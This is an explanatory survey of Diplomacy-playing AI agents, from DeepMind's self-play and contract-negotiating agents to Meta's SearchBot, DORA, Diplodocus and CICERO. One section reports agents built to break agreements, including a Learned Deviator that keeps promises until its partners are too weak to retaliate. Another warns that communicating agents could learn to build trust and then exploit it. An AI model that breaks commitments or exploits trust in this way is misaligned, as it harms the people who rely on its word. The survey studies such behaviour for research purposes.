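The new method is called Best Response Policy Iteration. An agent has a policy, which proposes orders, and a value function, and both start by imitating human games. A search procedure called Sampled Best Response then looks for orders slightly better than those the policy would normally give. For Germany, it works like this:

1. The program samples 16 complete sets of German orders, called candidates. In the main versions, half come from the original imitation policy and half from a policy produced later in training.
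2. It samples two sets of orders for the other six players.
3. It combines each candidate with each set of opposing orders, works out the next position from the rules, and asks the value function for Germany's expected final score there.
4. It averages the two estimates for each candidate and plays the candidate with the highest average.

The estimate for a candidate c in position s is Q(c) = ½[V(T(s, c, b₁)) + V(T(s, c, b₂))], where b₁ and b₂ are the opposing orders, T gives the next position and V is the value function. Suppose one candidate sends the fleet in Kiel to Denmark and gets values of 0.18 and 0.16, while another sends it to Holland and gets 0.20 and 0.12. The program chooses Denmark because its average is 0.17, compared with 0.16 for Holland.

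All seven powers choose their orders this way through many games. The researchers then train the policy to predict the chosen orders and the value function to predict the final results, and repeat the cycle with the improved versions.

The search looks only one turn ahead. If Austria gives up a move in spring to help Russia, hoping for help in the fall, the search will favor this only if the value function already scores the resulting position higher for Austria. The network receives only the current board, the board at the last movement phase and the orders given since then, so it has no direct record of a stab two years earlier, although the armies may still be where the stab left them.

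In the simplest version of the method, each new policy responds to the previous one. Training could then cycle, as when a rock-paper-scissors player keeps switching to beat the opponent's last choice. FPPI-2 (short for "fictitious play policy iteration") instead draws the opponents' orders from a randomly chosen earlier policy, so each new policy has to do well against policies from throughout training.

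### What the value function predicts

During self-play, a solo victory gave the winner a reward of 1 and everyone else 0. In a draw, each player's reward was their share of all owned centers. The agents had no way to agree to a draw, so the researchers stopped games at random, with a 5% chance each year after a minimum of two years.

This reward is calculated by dividing the end-of-game part of DipNet's reward by 34. Each center held in a draw therefore adds about 0.03, and the eighteenth center raises the reward from 0.5 to 1.

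Because the game ended at random, a capture was never worth only points, as it can be on the last turn of a tournament game. Holding one extra center for a single year added an expected 0.05 × 1/34, or about 0.15%, of the game's points. Any larger value in an early capture had to come from what happened afterward. Captures earned no reward of their own, so the value function had to learn that value from final results.

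As with DipNet, though, the training reward for a draw still depended on the centers an agent held at the end. In the tests, if a game reached a limit of about 80 game years without a winner, the survivors shared the point equally, as in draw-size scoring, so extra centers short of the 18 needed to win did not in themselves raise an agent's score. The new agents' higher test scores therefore suggest that their expansion helped them win, though training had also rewarded them directly for holding centers.

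### Results against DipNet and Albert

Anthony and colleagues mostly used the same one-against-six games as DipNet's designers, with 14.3% again an even share.

| One agent | Against six imitation DipNets | Against six FPPI-2 agents | Against six Alberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation DipNet | 14.3% | 1.4% | 42.0% |
| Self-play DipNet | 15.5% | 1.3% | 50.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 20.4% | 13.5% | 68.7% |
| Albert | 2.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

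FPPI-2 beat both DipNets, and its results against Albert make it unlikely that it had only found a weakness in the imitation policy it started from. Its lead is much clearer in games with six copies of FPPI-2 than in games with one. As with DipNet, part of that difference may come from how well the six copies work together, since the researchers note that the copies trained mostly with each other.

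FPPI-2 and its relatives were also easy to exploit. The researchers built opponents by applying Sampled Best Response to an agent's own policy and value function, and these opponents won up to 48% of games against six copies of that agent. Later agents outperformed FPPI-2, but researchers reused it as an exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy.

### Less peace and more help with attacks

Anthony and colleagues ran 1,000 self-play games for each network and looked at the first ten years of each game to see how training had changed the agents' behavior. They counted two powers as in conflict on a turn if either tried to enter a province the other occupied, entered or stayed in a center the other owned, or successfully helped someone else do so. They left out pairs too far apart to do any of this.

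Agents trained with Best Response Policy Iteration were at peace with their neighbors less often than the imitation agent. They gave other powers less support to hold a province but substantially more support to move into one. Unlike the actor-critic agent, they were about as consistent from one turn to the next as the imitation agent, so two powers at peace were still likely to remain at peace.

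Since the imitation agent was the starting point, the extra conflict came from training on game results and not from copying people. The measure counts any attack on a neighbor, including one who had no reason to expect cooperation, so an agent could cause more conflict by this measure without betraying anyone.

Anthony and colleagues warned that later agents that could communicate might learn to build trust and then exploit it, and they proposed studying this behavior in games like Diplomacy. The next project did so using explicit agreements, so researchers can count each one a player breaks.

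### Agreements that last one turn

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) kept the trained policy and value function fixed and added rules for negotiating. The agents exchange formal contracts rather than messages in natural language. Each contract is between two players and covers only the coming turn.

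In the simpler procedure, the only contract any two players can make is peace. Under it, neither may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a center the other owns, or help another unit do so. The program playing Germany, for example, simulates the next turn with and without a peace contract with France, and proposes peace if the contract raises Germany's average value. The contract takes effect if France proposes it too.

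In the second procedure, a contract lists the exact orders that both players will give to all their units. Each player may propose one contract to each of the others, then chooses one of the contracts it has proposed or received. Two players have a deal only if both choose the same contract. Germany therefore gains little by proposing a contract that benefits only Germany, because France will probably choose a better offer from England.

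The program ranks these contracts with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from game theory that multiplies the two players' gains over what each could expect without the deal. Suppose each player expects a value of 0.14 without a contract. A contract that gives them 0.20 and 0.15 has a product of 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006, while one that gives each of them 0.17 has a product of 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. The second contract ranks higher, even though its total gain is smaller. The estimate of what a player could get without the deal also accounts for possible deals with other players.

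At first the program forced agents to keep their contracts. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiating and silent agents. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when they could agree on exact orders, and up to 56% more often when they could only agree on peace. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game. Since both kinds of agent used the same policy and value function, the difference came from the ability to coordinate.

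### What breaking agreements gained

Agreements in Diplomacy are not binding, so Kramár and colleagues next wrote two kinds of agents that could break them. Both negotiate exactly as the honest agents do and differ from them only when choosing orders.

The Simple Deviator runs Sampled Best Response as if it had never agreed to its contracts, and it doesn't use its knowledge of what its partner has promised to do.

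The Conditional Deviator does use that knowledge. It assumes that its partners will keep their word, then finds its best orders overall and its best orders among those the contracts allow. If the best orders overall have a higher estimated value, it breaks the agreement. For example, if France has promised to keep its army out of Burgundy, a Conditional Deviator playing Germany can estimate what it would gain by attacking while France keeps that promise.

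Even the Simple Deviator won significantly more often than the honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often. The honest negotiators were ideal targets because they do not take past attacks into account. If the simulation predicts that a contract would be useful, an honest negotiator will sign it even with a partner that attacked it last turn, and will again assume that the partner will comply.

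A broken contract is also not always a stab. Violating a peace contract normally means attacking the other player or helping someone else to do it, but under the exact-order procedure, any change to the promised orders is a violation, even if it doesn't harm the partner. The researchers' figures for that procedure therefore cover all broken promises, not only stabs.

### Punishment

Kramár and colleagues tried two types of defensive agent. Both begin as honest negotiators, but if a player breaks a contract with them, they change how they treat that player for the rest of the game. The Binary Negotiator refuses all further contracts with that player, while the Sanctioning Agent tries to make that player lose.

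Normally an agent chooses the orders that maximize its own value, Vᵢ. After player j breaks a contract, a Sanctioning Agent instead maximizes Vᵢ − αVⱼ, where α is the weight it gives to lowering j's value. DeepMind used α = 1. Suppose one set of orders would give the Sanctioning Agent a value of 0.20 and the offender 0.30, while another would give them 0.17 and 0.15. Vᵢ − αVⱼ is −0.10 for the first set and 0.02 for the second, so the agent chooses the second, giving up 0.03 of its own expected score to reduce the offender's by 0.15.

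Refusing contracts greatly reduced the Conditional Deviator's advantage and in some mixes of players removed it. Sanctions worked better. When Sanctioning Agents were the majority, they won considerably more often than the deviators. Among honest players, they did as well as ordinary negotiators, because they behaved exactly like them until someone broke a contract.

This defense easily countered the Conditional Deviator, which breaks a contract whenever it expects even a slight gain. Its value function comes from games without contracts or sanctions, so its estimates leave out the harm of making a permanent enemy. It therefore tends to provoke punishment early in the game.

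### An agent that learned when to deviate

The researchers then built the Learned Deviator, which could adapt to punishment. It keeps its agreements until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking an agreement exceeds one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it plays as a Conditional Deviator.

The program measures the ability to retaliate as the smaller of two values, that of the deviator's strongest contract partner and the combined value of all players other than those two. If the deviator has a value of 0.60, its strongest partner 0.15 and everyone else 0.25, the measure is 0.15. If the partner instead has 0.38 and everyone else 0.02, the measure is 0.02. The game is then almost a two-player race, and the partner has good reason to attack the deviator anyway.

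Kramár and colleagues justify this use of value by noting that it correlates closely with a player's number of units or centers, and so with the player's ability to retaliate. Having more centers therefore helps protect a player from betrayal by its partner, in addition to any points the centers bring.

The researchers trained the Learned Deviator by searching over possible pairs of thresholds. For each pair, one Learned Deviator played more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents, and the researchers kept the pair that won most often.

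| Result for the best thresholds | Peace contracts | Exact-order contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a break | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Agents that broke agreements with players who punish it won about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%, a relative gain of 1.7%. The researchers describe this gain as slight, and it may be no more than chance. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on this comparison is nearly 3% over 40,000 games, and picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate its advantage.

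The share of games the Learned Deviator wins after breaking an agreement overstates the benefit of deviating, because the agent waits until it has a lot to gain and its partners can do little in response. A player in that position would often win without breaking any promise. The overall win rate better measures what deviation added.

Punishing another agent also sets the punisher back, so an agent that aims only to win may do better to stop punishing. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) acknowledge that this could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest having the same agents meet over many games, or tracking their reputations, so that breaking a promise has consequences in later games.

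### Which parts the agents learned

The experiments combine learned estimates with a good deal of hand-written behavior.

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Proposing plausible orders and estimating the final score | Learned from human games, then from self-play |
| The kinds of contract and the bargaining formula | Designed |
| Being able to break a contract at all | Designed |
| Breaking a particular contract on a particular turn | Calculated by a designed rule from the learned value function |
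| Punishing a player who breaks a contract | Designed |
| Waiting for a large gain and weak partners before breaking one | Designed |
| How large the gain and how weak the partners must be | Found by search |

The researchers built betrayal into the Conditional Deviator's selection rule. The agent has the same policy and value function as the honest negotiator, which keeps every promise, but a few lines of the rule differ and make it break any promise it would gain by breaking. Both networks were trained before contracts were introduced, so neither could have learned during training that breaking a promise was useful.

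The experiments showed how much an agent gains by breaking agreements. A deviator won two or three times as often against trusting partners, while against partners who punish, the best thresholds made it keep over 99% of its contracts. The designers did not decide these results in advance; they come from the rules of Diplomacy and the learned value function. They show that an agent trying to win has a reason to break agreements with trusting partners and keep them with partners who punish, but not that agents trained to win will learn to do either.

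Kramár and colleagues find it striking that the Learned Deviator resembles human players, who sometimes keep their promises for most of a game before one decisive late stab. The resemblance is partly built in, since the agent must stay honest until its first break and never returns to honesty afterward. But the search could have selected thresholds that led to early betrayals, and it selected ones that made them late and rare because those gave a higher win rate.

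The value behind these decisions also depended partly on supply centers, because the underlying training awarded points for them in a draw, although Kramár and colleagues treat the value as a chance of winning. When the Conditional Deviator breaks a peace contract to seize a center, its calculation can include the center's points as well as the unit it supports and any progress toward a solo.

A stronger test would use the same training to shape both what an agent promises and whether it keeps those promises. Kramár and colleagues propose developing the two together in future work. Researchers can now do something similar with language models, which write both their messages and their orders. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how training changes such models' behavior in games with full negotiation.

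## SearchBot, DORA and Diplodocus: search and self-play with and without human games

While DeepMind was training its agents, a team at Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) built three for the no-press game. SearchBot (2020) learned from human games and then searched for better orders during play. DORA (2021) learned only by playing against itself. Diplodocus (2022) also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from the way people play. DORA is the most useful of the three for answering the question DipNet left open, because any use it found for units or early centers can't have come from human games.

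### SearchBot: an equilibrium for one turn

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained an imitation policy on 46,148 games from webDiplomacy, using only the orders of players with above-average ratings. They also trained a value function to predict each player's final sum-of-squares score. On every turn, SearchBot uses the two networks like this:

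1. For each of the seven players, the program lists the complete sets of orders that the imitation policy rates most likely, usually five for every unit the player has.
2. To judge a combination of these orders, it lets the imitation policy play on for two or three movement phases and then asks the value function for each player's expected score.
3. It looks for an approximate equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player would gain much by switching alone.
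4. SearchBot plays its own part of that equilibrium.

The third step uses regret matching. Suppose Germany starts by choosing between Denmark and Holland with equal probability, and the orders sampled for the other players make Denmark worth 0.18 and Holland 0.14. Germany's average is 0.16, so the regret for Denmark rises by 0.02 and the regret for Holland falls by 0.02. In the next round the program chooses among the options with positive regret, in proportion to that regret, so Germany goes to Denmark. The other players adjust in the same way, and Germany can choose Holland again if their new orders make Denmark less attractive. The program repeats this at least 256 times.

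DeepMind's Sampled Best Response guesses the other players' orders and looks for good replies. SearchBot also works out how the others would reply. Gray and colleagues built a simpler agent, BRBot, that only replies to the imitation policy. BRBot scored 69.3% against six copies of that policy, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%, but only 11.1% against six SearchBots, which is less than an even share.

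In one printed example of the search, on the first turn of the game, nearly all of Germany's probability went to openings that send the fleet from Kiel to Denmark, with an estimated final score of about 21%. The estimate for holding all three units in place was about 6%. The gap is an estimate of how early expansion affects the final score. However, it is based on human games, where players who hold every unit on the first turn have often failed to submit orders, and this may make holding look worse than it is.

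### SearchBot against people

SearchBot played 116 games on webDiplomacy against people who didn't know it was a program. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and it won 16 games solo. It ranked 17th among 901 no-press players on the site. Most of these games used draw-size scoring, although the value function was trained to predict sum-of-squares scores. If every game had used sum-of-squares scoring, the average would have been 30.9%. Gray and colleagues fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so the result covers several versions of SearchBot.

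The top two finishers of the 2017 world championship also played repeatedly against six copies of an agent, looking for weaknesses. The two experts averaged a score of 39.1% against DipNet and 5.7% against SearchBot, over 35 games each. They scored against SearchBot only when playing as France.

The researchers described one recurring fault in SearchBot and published a commentary by Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, on seven games. They published no counts of how often SearchBot supported or attacked its neighbors.

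Late in the game, when one player is about to win and the others have to cooperate to stop it, SearchBot sometimes keeps attacking the players whose help it needs. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some of these positions the list of candidate orders had none that would prevent the loss. They also suspect that the network, which receives only the board and the most recent orders, poorly predicts how other players will respond to being attacked.

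Goff blames "AI greed" for a game in which SearchBot, playing France, let another player reach 18 centers. He writes that France should have stopped attacking Germany and helped Italy, and he suggests looking at the reward. But under sum-of-squares scoring, France gets nothing when another player wins solo, so the reward already favored stopping the attack. A better explanation is that the search missed the danger.

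In other games SearchBot was more patient. As England it passed up several chances to attack Russia and went on to win solo, in what Goff calls the best no-press game he had seen in ages. As Russia it appeared to signal an alliance to Turkey in 1903, but then built a fleet in Sevastopol, which gave Turkey warning of an attack. As Austria it stabbed at what Goff considers the right moment, just after gaining three builds, but later missed a winning move into St. Petersburg four turns in a row. Goff chose these games because they were interesting, so they don't show how often SearchBot played this way.

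The researchers voted for a draw on SearchBot's behalf whenever it had gone two years without gaining a center or its expected score fell below what an immediate draw would give.

### How DORA learned without human games

Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether an agent could learn Diplomacy with no human games at all. The difficulty is the number of possible orders, often more than 10²⁰ complete sets for one player on one turn. SearchBot avoids this by considering only what people would be likely to do. DORA, short for "Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration", has to find good orders itself. In each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

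1. **Propose orders.** A proposal network samples 250 sets of orders for each player and keeps up to 50 of the most likely.
2. **Compute an equilibrium.** Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among these candidates, with the value function rating the positions they lead to.
3. **Search for better orders.** The program takes orders that are already doing well, picks a place on the map and randomly changes the orders of the units next to it. It tries about 1,000 of these variations for a player. If the best one raises the player's expected score by more than 0.04, it joins the candidates and the program recomputes the equilibrium.
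4. **Play and learn.** The players usually follow the equilibrium and occasionally try a random candidate. Training then moves the value function toward the equilibrium's expected score, and the proposal network toward the orders the equilibrium uses.

The third step matters because a single good set of orders can be nearly impossible to find by chance. In a game against a person, an early version of DORA playing France had an army in Tyrolia, deep in Austrian territory, and rated its position highly. Austria had more than four million possible sets of orders, and only two would dislodge that army and cut off its retreat eastward. The program had considered neither, but human opponents soon found them. Changing a few neighboring orders at a time makes such moves much easier to discover, and the final version of DORA could produce this one without searching for it during play.

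### What DORA was rewarded for

DORA received no reward for capturing a center. In the two-player version, France against Austria on the full map, the final reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a win still required 18 centers. Bakhtin and colleagues score draws by sum-of-squares and describe no separate training reward for the seven-player game, so the reward in that game was presumably 1 for a solo win and a sum-of-squares share for a draw.

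The value of an early center therefore had to work its way back from the end of the game. The update for a position s, on a turn that brings no reward, is

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α Σ σ(a)V(f(s, a)),

where σ(a) is the probability of the combined orders a in the equilibrium, f gives the next position and α sets the size of the step. (The full version also discounts later rewards slightly.) If V(s) is 0.50, the equilibrium is worth 0.60 and α is 0.1, the new value is 0.51. Positions one turn away from a win gain value first, then the positions that lead to them. After enough games, owning Denmark in 1901 can raise the estimate for Germany, but only if owning it tends to lead to a better result. A short first stage of training, in which the value function learned directly from final results, speeded this up.

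### France against Austria

Five of the variant's best players, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the much harder side, for an overall score of 87%.

Some of that was luck, because DORA often has to randomize between orders and sometimes guesses right. After each turn, the researchers compared how well DORA's orders did with how well the orders it might have drawn would have done on average against the same opposing orders, and they subtracted the difference from the final result. This correction reduces the score to 78%, with a standard error of 4 points. However, an agent trained to exploit DORA won 85.8% of their games, even when DORA searched for better orders during play.

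These games are evidence on whether an agent can learn to use a resource without being rewarded for having it. France and Austria start with three units each, which are not enough to take 18 centers against a top player. DORA must have learned to turn centers into units and units into more centers, with no reward for having units and no human games to copy.

The evidence is indirect, because Bakhtin and colleagues report scores and one tactical example but no figures on builds or on how fast DORA expanded. They also do not say whether an agent could decline to build. If the program offered only full sets of builds, DORA learned where to build units and how to use them but never chose whether to build them. The reward still depended on centers, since a player wins by owning 18 of them. The 73% score over 13 games can't come from wins and losses alone, so at least one game was drawn, and center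 counts may have affected that score too.

### Seven players who had never met

With seven players the results were very different. The table gives average sum-of-squares scores, where an even share is again 14.3%. The last agent used DORA's training method but started from networks trained on human games, and during training it considered only orders proposed by the human imitation policy.

| One agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
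|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Human-initialized agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

A single DORA does slightly worse than average among SearchBots, while a single SearchBot among DORAs is almost wiped out. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random starting point, and each DORA also did badly when it played alone against six copies of the other. The first scored 7.5% and the second 3.2%. SearchBot's poor result therefore doesn't by itself show that DORA is the stronger player when other copies of it are in the game, or that those copies gang up on strangers.

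The researchers attribute this to the many equilibria in seven-player Diplomacy, since an agent that plays well in one can play very badly in another. For example, an Austrian army in Bohemia and a Russian army in Warsaw might both want to drive a German army out of neighboring Silesia. Either could move in while the other supports, but the support has to match the move.

| | Russia moves to Silesia | Russia supports Austria's move |
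|---|---|---|
| **Austria moves to Silesia** | Both bounce | Austria takes Silesia |
| **Austria supports Russia's move** | Russia takes Silesia | Nobody moves |

If every agent in a group has learned that Russia moves and Austria supports, the attack works each time. A group that has learned the reverse does equally well. When agents from the two groups play together, either both move and bounce, or both support a move that nobody makes, even though they are attempting the same attack. Players with press could agree on who moves in one message.

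In this kind of failure both players are trying to help, unlike in a stab or in the prisoner's dilemma that Paquette and colleagues used to explain DipNet's weak cooperation. DORA's low scores as an outsider are therefore not evidence that it betrays partners.

These results suggest that self-play teaches some things reliably and settles others by chance. A lone DORA scored well above an even share against six DipNets, which play like people, so some of its skill at taking and holding provinces carries over to players it has never met. Who moves and who supports, whom to join first and what counts as an offer of alliance seem to depend on the training run. The claim about taking and holding provinces is partly guesswork, since the researchers didn't compare the openings or center counts of the two DORAs. Two runs could both value centers but take different ones in a different order.

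Human games change which equilibrium an agent reaches. After 50,000 training updates, the human-initialized agent easily beat SearchBot, scoring 36.3% against six copies of it, but by 300,000 updates its score had fallen to 28.4%. More self-play made it worse at playing with, or at least against, human-like players.

### piKL: a penalty for playing unlike people

One remedy is to keep pulling the agent back toward human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced an algorithm called piKL that does this during search. Each player i maximizes

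Uᵢ = uᵢ − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the expected score, πᵢ is the player's policy and τᵢ is the imitation policy, called the anchor. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the option's expected score. Suppose people in Germany's position go to Denmark 90% of the time and to Holland 10%, but the agent expects a score of 0.20 from Holland and only 0.16 from Denmark. With λ = 0.1, it chooses Holland about 14% of the time, only slightly more often than people do. This rises to 86% with λ = 0.01 and to almost 100% with λ = 0.001. An option that people almost never choose needs a much larger advantage to be chosen often. If people went to Holland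 once in 10,000 games, the agent would still choose it only about 0.5% of the time with λ = 0.01.

Jacob and colleagues found that with λ = 0.1 the agent predicted human orders as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001 it was more human-like and slightly stronger than the same search with no penalty. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders correctly, and the human-initialized agent predicted 37.8%.

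A penalty on score-seeking can raise the score. Where success depends on matching other players' orders, the conventional move is often the better one, and without the penalty, small errors in a search's value estimates can lead to poor moves. CICERO also relies on piKL.

### Diplodocus in a tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) built Diplodocus by putting a version of piKL inside DORA's training loop. Diplodocus starts from networks trained on about 46,000 human games and then plays against itself. On every turn, the search penalizes departures from the anchor, which stays fixed during training, so the agent can't drift into private conventions as easily as DORA did. The penalty also made DORA's search for unusual orders unnecessary.

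The new version replaces the single λ with several types of player, each with its own λ. Some play almost exactly like the anchor and others mostly maximize their score, and the algorithm samples from these types while computing the equilibrium. When Diplodocus chooses its own orders, it uses a very low λ (0.0001 after the first turn), so it plays close to the best response while modeling the others as playing more or less like people. Of the two trained agents, Diplodocus-Low learned among types with λ of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High among types with λ of 0.01 and 0.1.

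Both Diplodocus agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which power it had. The researchers paid the people by the hour to remove any incentive to collude for a better result. For comparison, the tournament also included a retrained DORA and BRBot, a new agent trained as a best response to the imitation policy.

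| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Standard error | Rank by Elo among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games, and Elo ratings allow for the strength of the opposition. Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one had played twice and the other once. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Both learned by self-play with similar networks, but Diplodocus, which had stayed close to human play, scored twice as much in games with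 people.

### How the agents treated their neighbors

Bakhtin and colleagues showed three expert players seven games by each agent, with the names hidden, and asked about its strength and its ability to cooperate. Paquette's and Anthony's teams had counted supports, conflicts or stabs for their agents, but Bakhtin's team did not do so for these games.

All three experts thought DORA was poor. One wrote that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Another pointed to a game where DORA, playing France, attacked its only ally, Italy, and to one where, as Turkey, it kept expecting Russia not to attack. This expert also thought DORA failed to allow for vindictiveness.

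The likely reason is DORA's training. It learned only from games against copies of itself, which work out a new equilibrium each turn from the board and the latest orders. Such a copy will retaliate when that raises its expected score, but it won't keep retaliating for five years just because it was attacked. Attacking a neighbor therefore hurt the attacker less in training than it does against people, and DORA's estimate of what a captured center leads to would have been too high for games with people. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator had a similar problem when it broke contracts with players who punish that.

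BRBot played in almost the opposite style. One expert said it constantly signaled cooperation to everyone, which is much the same as signaling nothing, but still stabbed when an opportunity arose.

The experts disagreed about Diplodocus-Low. One called it exceptional, though it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes dropped one before benefiting from it. Another called it very weak. Each expert saw a different set of only seven games, so luck may explain the disagreement. But all three named one of the two Diplodocus agents as their preferred partner.

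One expert noticed that Diplodocus-High let weak allies survive even when its adjacent units could easily have taken their centers. Each of those centers would have raised its score under sum-of-squares scoring, and probably enlarged its army. The agent may have calculated that an ally was worth more than the extra center. It may also have kept a human habit, since people often spare useful allies and its training pulled it toward human play throughout. Rerunning the same positions without the anchor could help separate these explanations, but the researchers report no such test.

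## CICERO: expansion, alliances and betrayal in games with people

Meta's researchers presented CICERO in November 2022. Unlike Diplodocus, which had to guess its neighbors' intentions from their orders, CICERO can ask about them in private English conversations with the other six players. In its main test, those players were people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. A planner similar to Diplodocus's chooses CICERO's orders, and a language model writes its messages. Much of the argument about whether CICERO is honest depends on how the planner and the language model are connected.

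### From a conversation to a set of orders

Bakhtin and colleagues trained CICERO on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included messages, almost 13 million in all. In each negotiation period, CICERO repeats this cycle as messages come and go:

1. **Predict the other players' orders.** A network trained on human games reads the board, the recent orders and CICERO's conversations, and rates how likely each player is to choose each set of orders. The program keeps 35 sets per player and adjusts their probabilities with piKL, the search that balances expected score against resemblance to human play. It does this for one other player at a time, because England can't react to something CICERO has told only Germany.
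2. **Estimate the final score.** The program combines each set of its own orders with samples of what the other six might do, and asks a value function about the positions that result.
3. **Choose orders.** It picks the set with the highest expected score, after a small adjustment in favor of orders that fit the conversation.
4. **Write a message.** The planner gives the language model an "intent", which consists of the orders CICERO now plans to give and the orders it would like the recipient to give. The language model writes a message to match.
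5. **Filter the message.** Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and further checks drop messages that contradict the plan or would make it less likely to succeed.

When time runs out, CICERO plays its most recent plan. The conversation affects the choice of moves through the predictions in the first step and the adjustment in the third, but the language model never picks a move.

The piKL search also makes CICERO less easily misled by false messages. In one of the researchers' examples, the prediction network alone gives a 94% chance that England will convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, though England never agreed to this, and the network now gives an 85% chance that the army will go to Belgium. The network makes this error because people in human games usually send such thanks after a real agreement. The planner corrects it by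 taking into account whether the move would be good for England.

To train the language model to follow a plan, the researchers had to label millions of old messages with the orders each one referred to. The orders players gave were unreliable labels because some players had lied. A model trained on them might learn that "I'll support you" is followed by an attack. The researchers therefore removed the 5% of turns they estimated were most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They trained a network on the rest to predict orders from conversations, and used its predictions as labels. In a test on 194 messages, the labels included the orders mentioned in the message 97% of the time.

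### What the value function counts

The value function estimates each player's final score from the board. It learned through self-play without messages, with a penalty that kept play close to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues describe no reward for capturing a center, so a center captured in 1902 is worth whatever it adds to the expected final score.

That result was based on center counts, though, because league games used sum-of-squares scoring. The games ended after 1908, so a center captured that fall had no resource value. The value function receives the year and the scoring rule as inputs, so it could learn this if its training games ended on the same date.

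It outputs a single number for each player, which doesn't separate a center's value as points from its value as a resource. Like DipNet, CICERO started from human games, so it can't show that an agent would discover the use of centers by itself.

### A truce offer and three replies

One of the researchers' examples shows how a reply can change CICERO's plan. CICERO, playing France, has been fighting England, although both would gain by stopping. It proposes a truce that would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy. The researchers then tried three different replies.

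In the first, England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. CICERO now predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its own fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

In the second, England refuses, saying that France has been fighting it all game and might stab it. CICERO puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. It keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet against Edinburgh, one of England's home centers.

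In the third reply, England sounds friendly but asks for more. It will leave the Channel if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. Both are supply centers, and the planner calculates that vacating them would leave France too exposed. CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they can defend the coast.

Each of these replies changes CICERO's prediction of England's orders, and the planner looks for the best response to the new prediction. CICERO doesn't classify the replies as honest or deceptive. It cooperates only as long as it expects a higher score from cooperating than from fighting.

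### Forty games in an online league

CICERO played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between August 19 and October 13, 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. It averaged 25.8% of the points, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure adds little, because the six opponents in each game shared the remaining 74.2%, or about 12.4% each.

CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Nine people had a higher average, but six of them had played only one game. The strongest regular player averaged 35.1% over 11 games. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament held within the league.

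One person mentioned after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but nobody followed this up. The researchers told participants about CICERO only after the experiment, partly because players in an earlier no-press study had tried to find the agent in order to attack it. The results therefore show how CICERO does among people who treat it as another person. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also helped CICERO avoid detection by making its occasional odd messages less suspicious.

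The published results include CICERO's scores and its cross-power supports, but not how many centers it held each year or how often it stabbed other players. For each turn of the league games, the researchers compared CICERO's orders with those it would have given before any messages that turn, and with those Diplodocus-High would have given in the same position. They counted a support as coordinated if the move it supported took place.

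| Average per game | Supports for other powers | Effective supports, given or received | Coordinated supports for a move, given or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| CICERO before the turn's messages | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| People in the same games | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Diplodocus-High would have offered the most support, but less of it would have matched what the other player was doing. Messages help prevent this mismatch, which is also why the two DORAs that had learned different conventions failed. The comparison favors CICERO somewhat, because its partners chose their orders after talking to CICERO, not Diplodocus. Even so, people coordinated with each other about a third more often than with CICERO.

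### How much the messages helped

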